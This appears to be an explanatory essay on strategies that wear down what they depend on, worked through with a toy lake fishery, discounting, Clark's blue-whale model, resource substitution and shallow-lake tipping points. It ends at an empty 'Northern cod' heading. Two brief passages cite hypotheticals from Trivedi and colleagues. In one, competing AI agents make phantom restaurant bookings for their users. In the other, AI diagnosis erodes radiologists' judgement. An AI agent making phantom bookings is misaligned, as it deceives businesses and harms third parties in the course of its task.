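# Strategies that wear down what they depend on, and rationality over long stretches of time

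## What does it mean for a strategy to wear down what it depends on?

Some ways of pursuing a goal damage the things that make the pursuit possible. A fishing fleet that catches fish faster than they are replaced will have large catches for a while and small ones afterwards. A manufacturer that keeps forcing down the price it pays its only supplier may save money every year until the supplier closes. Economists have studied this pattern in fisheries and forests, game theorists in groups that share a resource, and philosophers in the theory of how people fit means to ends. No single text founded the subject. The practical puzzle is that a strategy can be going well by every measure the person following it looks at and still be on the way to failing.

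An instrumental strategy is a way of acting that someone chooses as a means to a further goal, as when people fish to eat or earn a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person shows instrumental rationality insofar as "she adopts suitable means to her ends". A dependency is anything outside the strategy that must keep working for the strategy to keep working, such as a fish stock, a supplier or a power grid. Erosion is a fall in a dependency's capacity caused by the strategy's reliance on it. If a drought shrinks a lake, the people who fish there lose some of what they depend on, but this is not erosion, because their fishing did not cause it.

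A strategy can wear down something it depends on that can't be counted, such as human judgement. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital system in which AI diagnosis has become standard in radiology. Junior radiologists learn from the AI's annotations, senior ones become less able to diagnose unaided because they no longer practise, and the AI keeps learning from doctors' confirmations of its own suggestions. The system therefore weakens the judgement it relies on to catch the AI's errors.

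### A lake with 100 fish

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 fish, and one person fishes it in rounds. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to that limit. If the number ever falls below 5, the lake yields no more fish. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses these rules, with tons of fish, to test how AI agents manage a shared resource, but one fisher is enough to show the arithmetic.

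If a fisher takes 50 of 100 fish, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the fisher can take 50 again. Twelve rounds of this yield 600 fish. If the fisher takes 60 instead, the remaining 40 double to 80. Taking another 60 leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third round the fisher wants 60 but can only take the 40 that are left. No fish remain for the last nine rounds, so the total catch is 160.

The sustainable yield is the most that the fisher can take each round without lowering the stock for the next. With *h* fish in the lake before the harvest, it is the largest catch *x* for which 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or half of *h*. For a full lake, that is 50. If the fisher takes 60, the sustainable yield drops to 40 after one round and 20 after two. The erosion is this fall in what the lake can sustain while the fisher's demand stays the same.

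This kind of damage can be reversed for a time, but only by taking less later. A fisher who takes 60 in the first round can take 30 in the second, which leaves 50 and brings the lake back to 100. The ten extra fish in the first round thus reduce the second catch by twenty. After two rounds at 60, recovery takes longer. The fisher can restore the lake by taking nothing in the third round and 30 in the fourth, but the four rounds together yield 150 fish, where steady fishing would have yielded 200. Once the lake falls below 5 fish, it won't recover even if fishing stops. A threshold is a level of damage like this, past which a system declines sharply or fails to recover when the pressure stops.

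In *‘Plenty of fish in the sea’?* (Robinet, 2025), Manuel Barange, who directs fisheries work at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains sustainable yield in banking terms: "we are extracting more than the interest the bank gives us". The FAO's newest assessment draws on 2,665 stocks. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 37.6 percent of them are classed as overfished and that the sustainably fished share has fallen to a new low of 62.4 percent. The sustainable share is higher by volume, at 72.6 percent of the assessed landings in 2023. The FAO says this is because large, productive stocks are managed better than cheap ones. Real stocks do not double on a fixed schedule, and nobody knows their sustainable yield exactly.

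### How far ahead the fisher looks

Whether 60 a round looks like a good plan depends on when someone adds up the catch.

| Plan | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 every round | 50 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| 60 every round, while the fish last | 60 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 50 for 11 rounds, then everything | 50 | 150 | 200 | 650 |

The greedier plan is ahead of steady fishing for three rounds, then falls behind in the fourth and never catches up. An agent's horizon is the length of time over which it counts the results of its actions. A fisher with a horizon of three rounds who had to choose between 50 and 60 would choose 60.

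The last row of the table shows that foresight alone does not protect the lake. A fisher who knows that the twelfth round is the last does best by taking 50 fish in each of the first eleven rounds and then all 100. Each of the first 50 fish left in the water becomes two by the next round, so leaving them increases the total catch. Leaving more than 50 adds nothing, because the lake holds at most 100. In the final round, leaving any fish only reduces the total. For a horizon of *T* rounds, the best total is 50(*T* + 1). A fisher who knows when the game ends can gain 50 extra fish by stripping the lake in the last round, however long the game.

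Taking 60 every round empties the lake and is a mistake even by the fisher's own goals, because it isn't the best plan for any number of rounds. With one round left, the fisher should take all 100, and with three, taking 50, 50 and then 100 yields 200 in total. By contrast, emptying the lake in a known final round is the best choice for someone who wants fish and has no use for the lake afterwards.

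In the lake example, adding rounds postpones the stripping but doesn't change behaviour before it. In other settings, a longer horizon changes behaviour from the start. *Treating the Future Equally*, a paper on planning problems in which later benefits count as much as earlier ones, describes a very simple model in which a longer horizon means keeping more capital and consuming less at each point in time.

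An agent with a horizon ignores benefits after a set date. Agents can also give benefits less weight the further away they are. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. With δ at 0.9, 50 fish in the next round count as much as 45 now, and 50 fish two rounds away count as much as 40.5. The totals in the table are calculated with δ at 1, and a low enough δ changes which plan comes out best.

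### Four routes to erosion

A figure such as 37.6 percent gives the share of stocks that are overfished but doesn't explain why people overfished them. Overfishing can happen for at least four reasons, and what would stop a fisher in one case may have no effect in another.

The fisher may not know the rule. Someone who believes the lake always refills to 100 has no reason to stop at 50. The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), describes the Norse settlers of Iceland, who came from a country of heavy clay soils and relied on their experience there when they cleared the forest for pasture. Icelandic soil is light volcanic ash. Once the plants that covered it were gone, the wind blew it away, and by Diamond's account half the topsoil was in the ocean within a few generations. The first farmers in Australia and on the Pacific island of Mangareva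 had even less to go on, because lush vegetation grew on soils with few nutrients left and nobody could yet measure the shortage.

Or the fisher may know the rule but give little weight to later rounds. Diamond's example is the international logging company that leases a tropical forest, clears it and moves on to the next country. The company is in the same position as the fisher in round twelve, as is anyone nearing the fixed date when their right to use a resource ends. The company can also replace the forest with another one. Diamond's poor reef fishers have no such substitute. They kill fish with dynamite and cyanide, knowing that this damages their future livelihood, because they need food for their children today. They presumably care about next year, though they act as if they did not.

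Competition can lead to the same result even among people who care a great deal about the future. Suppose five people fish the lake, so that a sustainable share is 10 fish each, but four of them take 20. Twenty fish remain. If the fifth person takes only 10, the other 10 double to 20, and the other four, who want 80 fish between them, will try to catch those too. The fifth has in effect bred fish for the others. This is the problem of a shared resource, a stock that several agents draw on, where whatever one takes is lost to the rest. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a similar problem with restaurant reservations in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, the restaurants' own systems overbook in response, and tables stand empty in restaurants that are nominally full. Each system does its job, but together they ruin the reliability of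 bookings, which they all depend on.

A strategy can also wear down what it depends on in steps that seem too small to worry about. Suppose the lone fisher takes 51 fish each round, one more than the sustainable yield. The stock at the start of each round runs 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38, and in the sixth round the fisher takes the last 38. One extra fish a round has cut the total catch from 600 to 293. The stock falls by only 2 fish at first and then by 4, which nobody would notice in a lake where fish numbers also fluctuate for other reasons. Diamond borrows the politicians' phrase "creeping normalcy" for slow trends hidden by such fluctuations.

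Small steps can also add up across many people. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn wrote of a "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts, the train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could and kept the train in reserve. Fares did not cover the service, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. The service failed from too little use, because travellers relied on it as a fallback but paid for it only when they rode. Their dismay is weak evidence that they would have paid enough to keep it, but no one ever offered them that choice. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist Odum applied Kahn's idea to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost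 half their marshland between 1950 and 1970 as hundreds of small tracts were converted. Odum argues that no one planned this loss and that the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes if asked.

In practice, the routes overlap. A fleet may underestimate the damage, discount the future and face rivals all at once. Distinguishing the routes is still useful, because better information would have helped the Norse farmers but would make no difference to the logging company.

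### Three strengths of the claim

The implications for rationality depend on how much one wants to claim, and one can easily slide from a modest claim to an ambitious one.

The weakest version of the claim is that some strategies that work at first undermine themselves. One case is enough to establish it, provided that the strategy worked, something it depended on then failed, and the strategy caused that failure. Famous examples can fail any of these conditions. Diamond opened with Easter Island, whose people, in this telling, cut down their whole forest and then lost 90 percent of their population in a collapse. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, a study of the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950, rejects a severe population crash in the 1600s. That result doesn't address the loss of the forest, but a society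 that loses its forest and carries on has eroded a dependency without defeating itself. Trivedi and colleagues make a somewhat stronger claim, about a whole class of strategies, when they call one-sided optimisation "self-undermining". They argue that the harder an AI system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other people and systems adapt and make those patterns obsolete.

On a stronger version of the claim, ignoring what one depends on is a defect of rationality. Counts of ruined fisheries can't settle whether people should meet this standard, because they only record what people do. Invented cases are more useful here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes one from Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way of baking a loaf, but it would use all the flour, so he couldn't bake the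 cake and the display would fail. The entry concludes that Kenny presumably has no reason to bake the giant loaf at all.

Kenny can see the flour, however. The same entry distinguishes whether a person's attitudes and actions fit together from what the person has reason to do, and these can differ. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin and mixes it with tonic is acting coherently, but on some theories has no reason to do it. The fisher who believes that the lake always refills is in the same position. Whether that fisher is irrational or only misinformed depends on which of these we mean by rationality, and perhaps on whether the fisher could have checked.

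We can judge the rationality of a single harvest or of the whole run of twelve. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum objects that many theories of rational agency concentrate on instantaneous choices between sharply defined outcomes. He thinks the core of instrumental rationality lies in how it governs the pursuit of long-term ends that are partly open. Rationality judged over a whole course of action can be called "time-extended rationality", although the phrase has no settled technical meaning.

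The strongest version of the claim is that any rational agent with a long horizon will preserve what it depends on. The historian Joseph Tainter, whom Diamond quotes and disagrees with, came close to this when he doubted that complex societies would do nothing while their resource base visibly deteriorated. The claim covers every such agent, so one real exception would refute it, however many well-kept fisheries support it. The fisher who strips the lake in round twelve looks like an exception. A defender can fairly answer that the fisher no longer depends on the lake by then. But by the same reasoning, loggers who can always move on don't depend on any one forest, so the claim doesn't predict that they will preserve it. The defender also needs a way to judge whether an agent is rational without looking at whether it preserved what it depends on, because otherwise the claim is true by definition.

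Tuna stocks were once close to collapse, and Robinet reports that 87 percent of the major stocks are now sustainably fished. Barange credits monitoring, management and compliance for the recovery. It therefore supports the strongest claim only to the extent that it came from the fleets' own foresight rather than from the rules imposed on them.

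## When is it rational to use up something you depend on?

Ignorance and rivalry both ruin fisheries, so a fair test of whether it can be rational to wear down something you depend on has to exclude them. Suppose one person owns the lake, knows how it works and can fish it forever. The only thing left to specify is how much weight the owner gives to later catches.

### The discounted lake

Taking 50 fish every round for ever is worth, in terms of fish now,

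50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

Stripping the lake is worth 100 whatever δ is, because the whole return comes at once. The steady plan is worth 500 when δ is 0.9, far more than stripping the lake, but only about 83 when δ is 0.4. The two plans are worth the same when δ is 1/2.

An owner who leaves a fish in the water gives up one fish now and gets two next round, which are worth 2δ now. Leaving it is therefore better if 2δ is more than 1, which is why the threshold is δ = 1/2. Economists usually express δ as a discount rate, ρ, the extra return someone requires for waiting one period, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ). A δ of 1/2 is a discount rate of 100 percent a round, the same rate at which the remaining fish multiply.

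The same rule holds with other numbers. If the remaining fish grow at a fixed rate *g* until they reach 100, conserving beats stripping exactly when *g* is greater than ρ. With growth of 5 percent a round, the owner of a full lake can take at most 4.76 fish a round forever. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that income is worth 163 fish, more than the 100 from stripping the lake, so the owner should conserve it. At 8 percent, the income is worth 64 fish, so the owner should strip the lake.

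### Clark and the blue whale

Few people discount the future at 100 percent a year, but a lower rate can be enough to make it rational to use up a population of large animals, because few such populations double every year. The mathematician Colin Clark disproved the 1962 conclusion of the economists Crutchfield and Zellner that a private owner would never push a fishery below the stock that gives the largest sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount that two of his 1973 articles caused "something of a sensation" because they showed that a rational sole owner could deliberately drive a stock to the brink of extinction.

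In the model they set out, a stock of size *x*, in waters that can hold *G*, grows by *rx*(1 − *x*/*G*) per period. The rate *r* is how fast a very small stock grows, and crowding slows growth as the stock rises. The largest sustainable yield comes at half of *G*. If a fish costs the same to catch however few remain, the owner's best stock is the one at which

*r*(1 − 2*x*/*G*) = ρ, or *x* = (*G*/2)(1 − ρ/*r*).

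With *r* at 5 percent, an owner who discounts at 1 percent keeps the stock at 40 percent of what the water can hold, and one who discounts at 4 percent keeps it at 10 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent or more, no positive stock satisfies the equation, and extinction is the best plan if the last fish still sells for more than it costs to catch. Clark also gave a stricter condition for extinction, which requires that the last fish be profitable and the discount rate be more than twice *r*.

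His example was the blue whale. Onofri and Nunes (2015), in *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*, estimate that it reproduces by perhaps 4 to 5 percent a year at most, which is less than other investments can pay. In the University of Houston radio script *Economics of Environment*, a hypothetical company that had killed every blue whale in 1960 would now earn more from interest on the profit than it could from whaling.

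The arithmetic in this story is less secure than it appears. By Clark's stricter condition, the other investment would have to pay more than 8 to 10 percent. Struben models the same case in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* with a reproductive potential of about 10 percent, which would raise the required return to 20 percent. The story also depends on the price holding up while one company sells every blue whale in the ocean. Perrings and Kinzig (2018) point out in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory* that Clark assumed whales would not gain enough in value to make up for their slow growth. By their account, only the rising cost of reaching the remaining whales could prevent extinction in his model.

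### How many are left, and what they cost to catch

Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The optimal extinction of a renewable natural resource*, dropped the assumption that the hundredth fish in a catch is worth as much as the first. They found that a discount rate above the growth rate then makes extinction the best plan only when the initial stock is small. If the stock is large enough, extinction need not be optimal even at an infinite discount rate.

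Suppose the lake's owner cares only about the present round but can use only 40 fish a round. If the lake is full, the owner takes 40 and leaves 60, which breed enough to refill it. If it holds 79, the owner leaves 39, which become 78, then leaves 38, which become 76, and the stock shrinks faster each round until it is gone. Above the dividing line of 80 fish, the lake survives because the owner has no use for more than 40, even though the owner gives no thought to the future.

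Thresholds can have the opposite effect, making extinction profitable even for a patient owner. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that if a species has a minimum viable population, extinction is the most profitable plan from any stock close enough to that minimum, even when the discount rate is below the growth rate. Just above the minimum, births barely exceed deaths, so the stock recovers slowly. Suppose the excess over the minimum grows by 10 percent a year. A stock one tonne above the minimum needs about 41 years to be 50 tonnes above it, and a stock half a tonne above needs seven years more. The wait lengthens as the starting stock gets closer to the minimum, and at any positive discount rate some waits are too long to be worthwhile. An owner who takes over a fishery that rivals have run down may therefore have good reason to fish it to extinction.

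Cropper's proof requires that catching some animals below the minimum is profitable. It also assumes that the resource is not essential for survival, so it has little bearing on things the owner could not live without.

As fish become scarce, the rising cost of catching them usually protects the last ones. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) responds to an earlier model in which slow growth could be enough to make extinction optimal. It assumes instead that each fisher's catch falls towards zero as the fish thin out. Suppose a day's work catches one fish for every 50 in the lake, and the owner could earn the value of half a fish by working elsewhere that day. A day's fishing brings in two fish when the lake holds 100, but only half a fish when it holds 25. The owner stops at that point, however impatient, because other work pays just as well.

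Sinn allowed two exceptions. Animals that gather in groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch down to the last one. Costs may also stop the fishing only after too few fish are left for the population to recover. If the fish in this lake were doomed once their number fell to 30 instead of 5, stopping at 25 would not save them.

Researchers still dispute how often costs protect real fisheries. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues reported evidence that the most profitable stock is larger than the one with the largest sustainable yield, and that extinction is not a threat even at high discount rates. Clark and colleagues replied in 2010. In Munro and Sumaila's account of the exchange, the catch depends on fishing effort raised to a power α and on the stock raised to a power β. Extinction is never optimal if α + β is more than 1, but some combination of prices, costs and discount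 rates makes it optimal if the sum is 1 or less. Grafton's estimates for one of the fisheries add up to exactly 1, so extinction could be optimal there.

### When fish in the water are worth something

An owner may also benefit from the fish that stay in the lake, for instance because a fuller lake costs less to fish. If each fish present at the start of a round is worth a fraction *s* of a caught fish, leaving a fish is better than catching it when 2δ(1 + *s*) is more than 1. An owner with a δ of 0.4 strips the lake when *s* is zero and preserves it when *s* is above 0.25.

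Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, proved a general version of this. If the benefit from the stock itself is strong enough, conserving can be best even when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate at every stock size. In their worked example, one more unit left in the water never adds more than 1.37 units to the next stock. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the owner never drives the stock to extinction. At 45 percent, the owner drives a small stock to extinction but conserves a large one. At 47 percent, the owner conserves only medium-sized stocks. A bigger stock in this example makes it less worthwhile to leave fish for later, so the owner of a very large stock would cut it to a size where the best next step was to take the rest. Taking everything immediately is better.

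Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with fishing. Munro and Sumaila note that the value people place on a species' existence can restrain a public manager even where harvest costs do not. Fraser, Roberts and Brock, in *The economics of species extinction*, cite a model by Bertram and Quaas in which extinction is never optimal once the value of biodiversity is counted. A manager who counts these values keeps the stock partly as an end in itself, so this restraint isn't evidence that rational agents preserve the means to their ends.

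### Good years and bad years

Even a well-informed owner can't know next year's weather. In *Stochastic Growth, Conservation of Capital and Convergence to a Positive Steady State*, Mitra and Roy (2022) let growth vary at random and found that risk aversion has two opposing effects. A cautious owner has a reason to leave more, to guard against lean years, but also a reason to take more, because a catch now is certain and next year's is not. Conservation is likely to be optimal when risk aversion is low or high, and extinction may be optimal in between. Their condition for avoiding extinction is easier to meet than one they published in 2006, which guaranteed that the stock would stay above a fixed floor.

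Suppose that every 100 fish left behind become 300 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, with even odds and no upper limit. The owner has to leave about 82 percent of the stock each year to stop it from dwindling in the long run. How much an owner chooses to leave depends on relative risk aversion, where a higher number means more caution. If the discount factor δ is 0.75, an owner with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 leaves 84 percent, an owner with 1 leaves 75 percent, and an owner with 2 leaves 94 percent. Of the three stocks, only the one belonging to the owner with 1 shrinks towards nothing.

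### Stocks that never regrow

Oil and copper have a sustainable yield of zero because extracting any fixed amount year after year eventually uses them up. Their owners can only choose how fast to extract them and what to do with the proceeds. The economist Harold Hotelling answered the first question in 1931. By his rule, as Perrings and Kinzig explain it, an owner is indifferent between extracting a resource and holding it when its net price rises at the rate that other assets earn. If a tonne of ore brings a profit of 100 dollars today and other assets earn 5 percent a year, the owner should dig it up now unless the profit will be at least 105 dollars next year. Digging faster lowers today's price and leaves less to sell later, so extraction spreads out over time.

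To calculate the return on keeping a living stock, Perrings and Kinzig add the growth rate of the population to the growth rate of its price. A population that grows by 4 percent a year is worth keeping when other investments return 8 percent, if each animal also gains 4 percent a year in value. The conclusion that Clark's whales were not worth keeping depends on the assumption that their value would not rise fast enough.

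### Replacing what is gone

When a society depends on an exhaustible resource, how it uses the proceeds matters more than how fast it extracts the resource. In 1974 the economist Robert Solow showed that such a society can keep its consumption constant forever if produced capital, such as machines and buildings, can replace the resource easily enough. In 1977 the economist John Hartwick gave a rule for doing this, which is to invest all the profit from extraction in produced capital.

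In the standard version, output is *K*ᵃ*R*ᵇ, where *K* is capital and *R* is the amount of the resource used each year. The resource earns a share *b* of output, and a society that follows Hartwick's rule invests those earnings, so it adds the same amount to its capital every year while output stays level. To keep output level as capital grows, resource use must fall in proportion to *K* raised to the power −*a*/*b*. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, doubling the capital cuts the resource needed to an eighth. Total use over all time is then finite, so a large enough deposit lasts forever. If *b* is at least as large as *a*, use falls too slowly and any deposit eventually runs out.

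When the formula holds, a society can run its resource down towards nothing without losing income. The usual objection is that the formula doesn't hold for some natural capital. A second boat can't replace missing fish, and adding more machines doesn't let them run on almost no energy. Fraser and colleagues follow the economist Partha Dasgupta in treating the economy as embedded in the environment, which limits what the economy can do. They add that economists can put a value on losing one species while knowing little about what else would be lost with it.

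Even a good substitute may not last. Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, find signs that shark species are being depleted one after another. Their model shows how this can happen when demand shifts from a vanishing species to the ones that remain. The total harvest holds up for a while, so each switch looks like successful substitution even though it only moves the depletion to another species. The whaling company in the radio story could leave whaling because the rest of the economy was still there to pay it interest, but a whole society can't do the same with everything it depends on, because nothing would be left to pay the interest.

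### Is impatience a mistake?

A high discount rate can come from a good return elsewhere or from pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Even an owner with no time preference does better by selling every whale if the whales grow at 5 percent a year and the proceeds can earn 8 percent, because the interest will exceed the sustainable yield every year from then on. The same is true of any slow-growing stock, as long as a better investment is available and reliable.

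Without such an investment, the answer depends on time preference, and people have long disputed whether time preference is rational. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. At 5 percent a year, one fish today outweighs 131 fish a century from now, and critics see no difference between those fish except the date. They generally accept discounting for the chance that the later benefit never arrives, because that discount reflects probability rather than time preference.

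One defence is that means-end rationality takes a person's ends as given. Someone who cares less about the distant future has different ends from Ramsey's and may pursue them without error. Ramsey objected to discounting on ethical grounds, and he was writing about how much a nation should save. His objection is strongest when the people harmed are not the people who took the fish. If a single owner bears every consequence, a critic has to show that the owner is imprudent, which is harder. Munro and Sumaila think it reasonable to suppose that society discounts the future less than private owners do. If so, stripping a stock can be worthwhile for its owner even when society would rather keep it.

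Other defences of discounting point to problems that arise without it. With δ at 1, taking 50 fish a round for ever and taking 40 both add up to infinity, so the totals can't rank them. Comparing running totals fixes this fairly easily, since 50 a round is ahead after any number of rounds. A harder problem is that any permanent gain, however small, outweighs any finite sacrifice. The owner would have to give up 50 fish today for one extra fish every century, for ever. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that people alive now can't be morally required to sacrifice so much, and that they may give their own generation some priority.

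This seems a good reason to allow a δ slightly below 1, but it doesn't justify a δ of 0.4. The dispute hardly matters for a lake whose fish double every round, because any owner with a δ above 1/2 will preserve it. It matters a great deal for whales and old forests, where a discount rate of a few percent can change whether it is rational to use them up.

### An owner with nothing else

The strongest version of the claim is that any rational agent with a long horizon will preserve what it depends on. The owner in Clark's model has an endless horizon but may still use up the stock, because the owner can count all later results and give them little weight. A defender can answer, as with the fisher in the last round, that an owner with money in the bank no longer depends on whales.

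That answer doesn't apply to an owner who has only the lake. If we set the threshold aside and the owner lives on fish alone, each halving of the catch is as bad as the one before, so a catch of zero would be infinitely bad. With δ at 0.4, the best plan is still to take 60 percent of the stock every round. The catch is 60 fish, then 48, then about 38, and it keeps shrinking by a fifth each round, although the owner could take 50 a round for ever. This owner has full knowledge, no rivals, no substitute for the fish and no last round. Mitra and Roy work with the same kind of economy, with only one good to live on.

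With the threshold back in place, the owner stops short of emptying the lake, because falling below 5 fish would mean never catching anything again. The decline ends with 10 fish in the lake and a catch of 5 a round. The owner has kept some fish in the lake but given up nine-tenths of what it could yield.

A defender of the strongest claim who means more than bare survival therefore has to argue that a δ of 0.4 is itself irrational. They also have to argue this about a discount rate of 2 percent, because that rate would start the same decline if the fish grew by only 1 percent a round. Means-end rationality gives no reason to call a 2 percent rate irrational if it takes the weights people put on the future as given.

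## What happens when the dependency is hidden or the damage comes late?

The whalers in Colin Clark's model know how fast whales breed and may still choose to use them up. Someone who wants a lake to last for ever, and who values later years almost as much as the present, can still ruin it without meaning to, either by misjudging how much it can withstand or by waiting for signs of damage that appear only once the damage is hard to undo.

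### How a clear lake turns green

Fertiliser and waste water carry phosphorus into shallow lakes, where it feeds algae. The algae cloud the water, and the plants on the lake bed die from lack of light. Water fleas, which eat algae, disappear with the plants. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, point out that farmers use these lakes to absorb their run-off, while anglers, swimmers and water companies need them to stay clear.

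Their model tracks *x*, the amount of phosphorus in the algae. In each unit of time, *x* changes by

*a* − *bx* + *x*²/(*x*² + 1).

The load, *a*, is the phosphorus that enters from outside. The lake loses *bx* through outflow and settling. The last term, the phosphorus that returns from the lake bed, is tiny in a clear lake, rises steeply as the water clouds, and levels off at 1.

With *b* at 0.6 and a load of 0.1, the lake can settle in either of two states. In the clear state, *x* is 1/3, and the lake loses 0.2 in each unit of time and gains 0.1 from the farms and 0.1 from its own bed. In the green state, *x* is 1, and the lake loses 0.6 and gains 0.1 from the farms and 0.5 from its bed. The lake drifts to the clear state when *x* is below 1/2 and to the green state when *x* is above 1/2.

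If the farms raise the load slowly, the clear lake gets a little greener until the load reaches 0.1021. Past that point the lake can no longer settle in a clear state, and *x* climbs from 0.41 to more than 1. Returning the load to 0.1 does not clear the lake, because the green lake gets five times as much phosphorus from its own bed as from the farms. The load has to fall to just under 0.09 before the lake clears, and then the farms can return to 0.1.

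How far the load has to fall depends on *b*, as these figures from the equation show.

| Loss rate *b* | Clear lake turns green at a load of | Green lake clears at a load of | Cut needed from the tipping load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | never | no cut is enough |

A lake with *b* above about 0.65 has no tipping point and recovers as smoothly as it declined. In *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) call such lakes reversible. They call a lake hysteretic if it recovers only after an extreme cut in phosphorus, and irreversible if cutting phosphorus alone never restores it.

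Between the two tipping loads, managers can also try to force the lake back by changing its food web directly, according to *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008). In the example with a load of 0.1, any single push that takes *x* from 1 to below 1/2 is enough.

A manager who fully understands the model can still choose to keep the lake close to its tipping point. Mäler and colleagues weigh the farms' gains against the harm to the lake, and with the weights they use for most of the paper, the best load is 0.1, only 2 percent below the tipping load. If people care much less about clear water, the best plan is to let the lake turn green, which is a choice to use up the resource, like the one Clark's whalers make.

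### Damage that shows up late

A lake that has passed its tipping load may look healthy for a long time. Suppose the model's unit of time is a year, *b* is 0.6, and the farms raise the load from 0.1 to 0.103. Phosphorus then takes about 119 years to rise from 0.33 to 0.5. At its slowest it rises by less than a quarter of a percent a year, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. The much larger rise from 0.5 to 0.9 takes only 47 years.

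For those first 119 years, the farms could save the lake by cutting their load 3 percent, back to 0.1. Nothing visible happens at the end of that period, but the cut they need starts to grow as phosphorus builds up, until the load has to fall to just under 0.09.

Real lakes have been similarly slow to recover. Jacqui Meyers, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a lake, apparently Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a new treatment plant cut phosphorus from outside by 80 percent in 1973. The oxygen-starved conditions had still not reversed by 1981 because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. Farm soils can hold even more phosphorus. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter says that this kind of pollution is not reversible without substantial changes in how people manage soil. The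 thousand years in the headline must be a projection, unlike the eight years without recovery observed at the lake.

Ecologists have looked for early warnings. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tried six possible indicators on a simulated lake and found that one based on rapid fluctuations gave the most notice, even to an observer with incomplete information about the lake. Whether that is enough notice depends partly on how quickly the lake responds to a cut in phosphorus, since a slower lake needs an earlier warning.

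### Managing a threshold nobody can locate

Managers rarely know the load at which a system tips. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, give the shift some chance of happening each year and study how that chance changes the best policy for a single owner who sells fish at a constant price and cost. The effect depends on what the shift destroys and whether the owner's fishing makes it more likely.

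Take a stock that grows by 20 percent a year when small, and an owner who discounts at 4 percent. With no risk of a shift, the owner does best to keep the stock at 40 percent of what the water can hold. Polasky and colleagues' rule then gives these targets when there is a 4 percent yearly risk at that level:

| If the shift happens | Risk the owner cannot affect | Risk that doubles when the stock halves |
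|---|---|---|
| It wipes out the stock | 30% | 44% |
| It cuts the water's capacity by a quarter | 40% | 42% |

An outside risk of losing everything works like a higher discount rate. The owner adds the 4 percent risk to the 4 percent discount rate and fishes harder, as a landowner might fell timber early in a forest likely to burn. If the fish would survive the shift but grow more slowly, the owner gains nothing by catching them early, and the target stays at 40 percent.

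When fishing raises the risk of the shift, the owner can lower that risk by leaving more fish in the water. If the shift would only slow growth, this always makes the owner more cautious. If it would wipe out the stock, the owner has a reason to protect the fish and also a reason to catch them before they are gone. In the table, the reason to protect them is stronger. If fishing had only a slight effect on the risk, the reason to catch them would be stronger, and the target would fall below 40 percent.

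More uncertainty can call for less caution. Polasky and colleagues cite a model by Brozovic and Schlenker in which the best policy becomes more careful as random variation increases, but only up to a point. When the variation gets very large, restraint does so little to prevent the shift that it is no longer worthwhile.

### What it is worth to wait

If people will know more about a threshold next year, they have a reason to put off anything they can't undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this reason holds even for someone who cares only about average results.

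Imagine a town beside a lake that heavy farming would permanently turn green. Farming heavily now would bring an immediate gain of 10. By next year, a study will show how much the town needs clear water. There is an even chance that heavy farming will then bring a further gain of 40, and an even chance that it will bring a loss of 30. Going ahead now is worth 10 + 20 − 15, or 15 on average. If the town waits, it gives up the 10 but can go ahead next year after good news and leave the lake alone after bad news. Waiting is better because it is worth half of 40, or 20 on average.

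If *D* is the later gain from going ahead, the value of being able to decide after the study is

E[max(*D*, 0)] − max(E[*D*], 0),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. Here it is 20 − 5 = 15. The town should go ahead now only if the immediate gain is more than 15.

This assumes that the town gives next year full weight. With a discount factor below 2/3, it should go ahead at once. Waiting also has no value if the town would learn nothing from the study, or if it could find out what the lake is worth only by ruining it.

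### Northern cod

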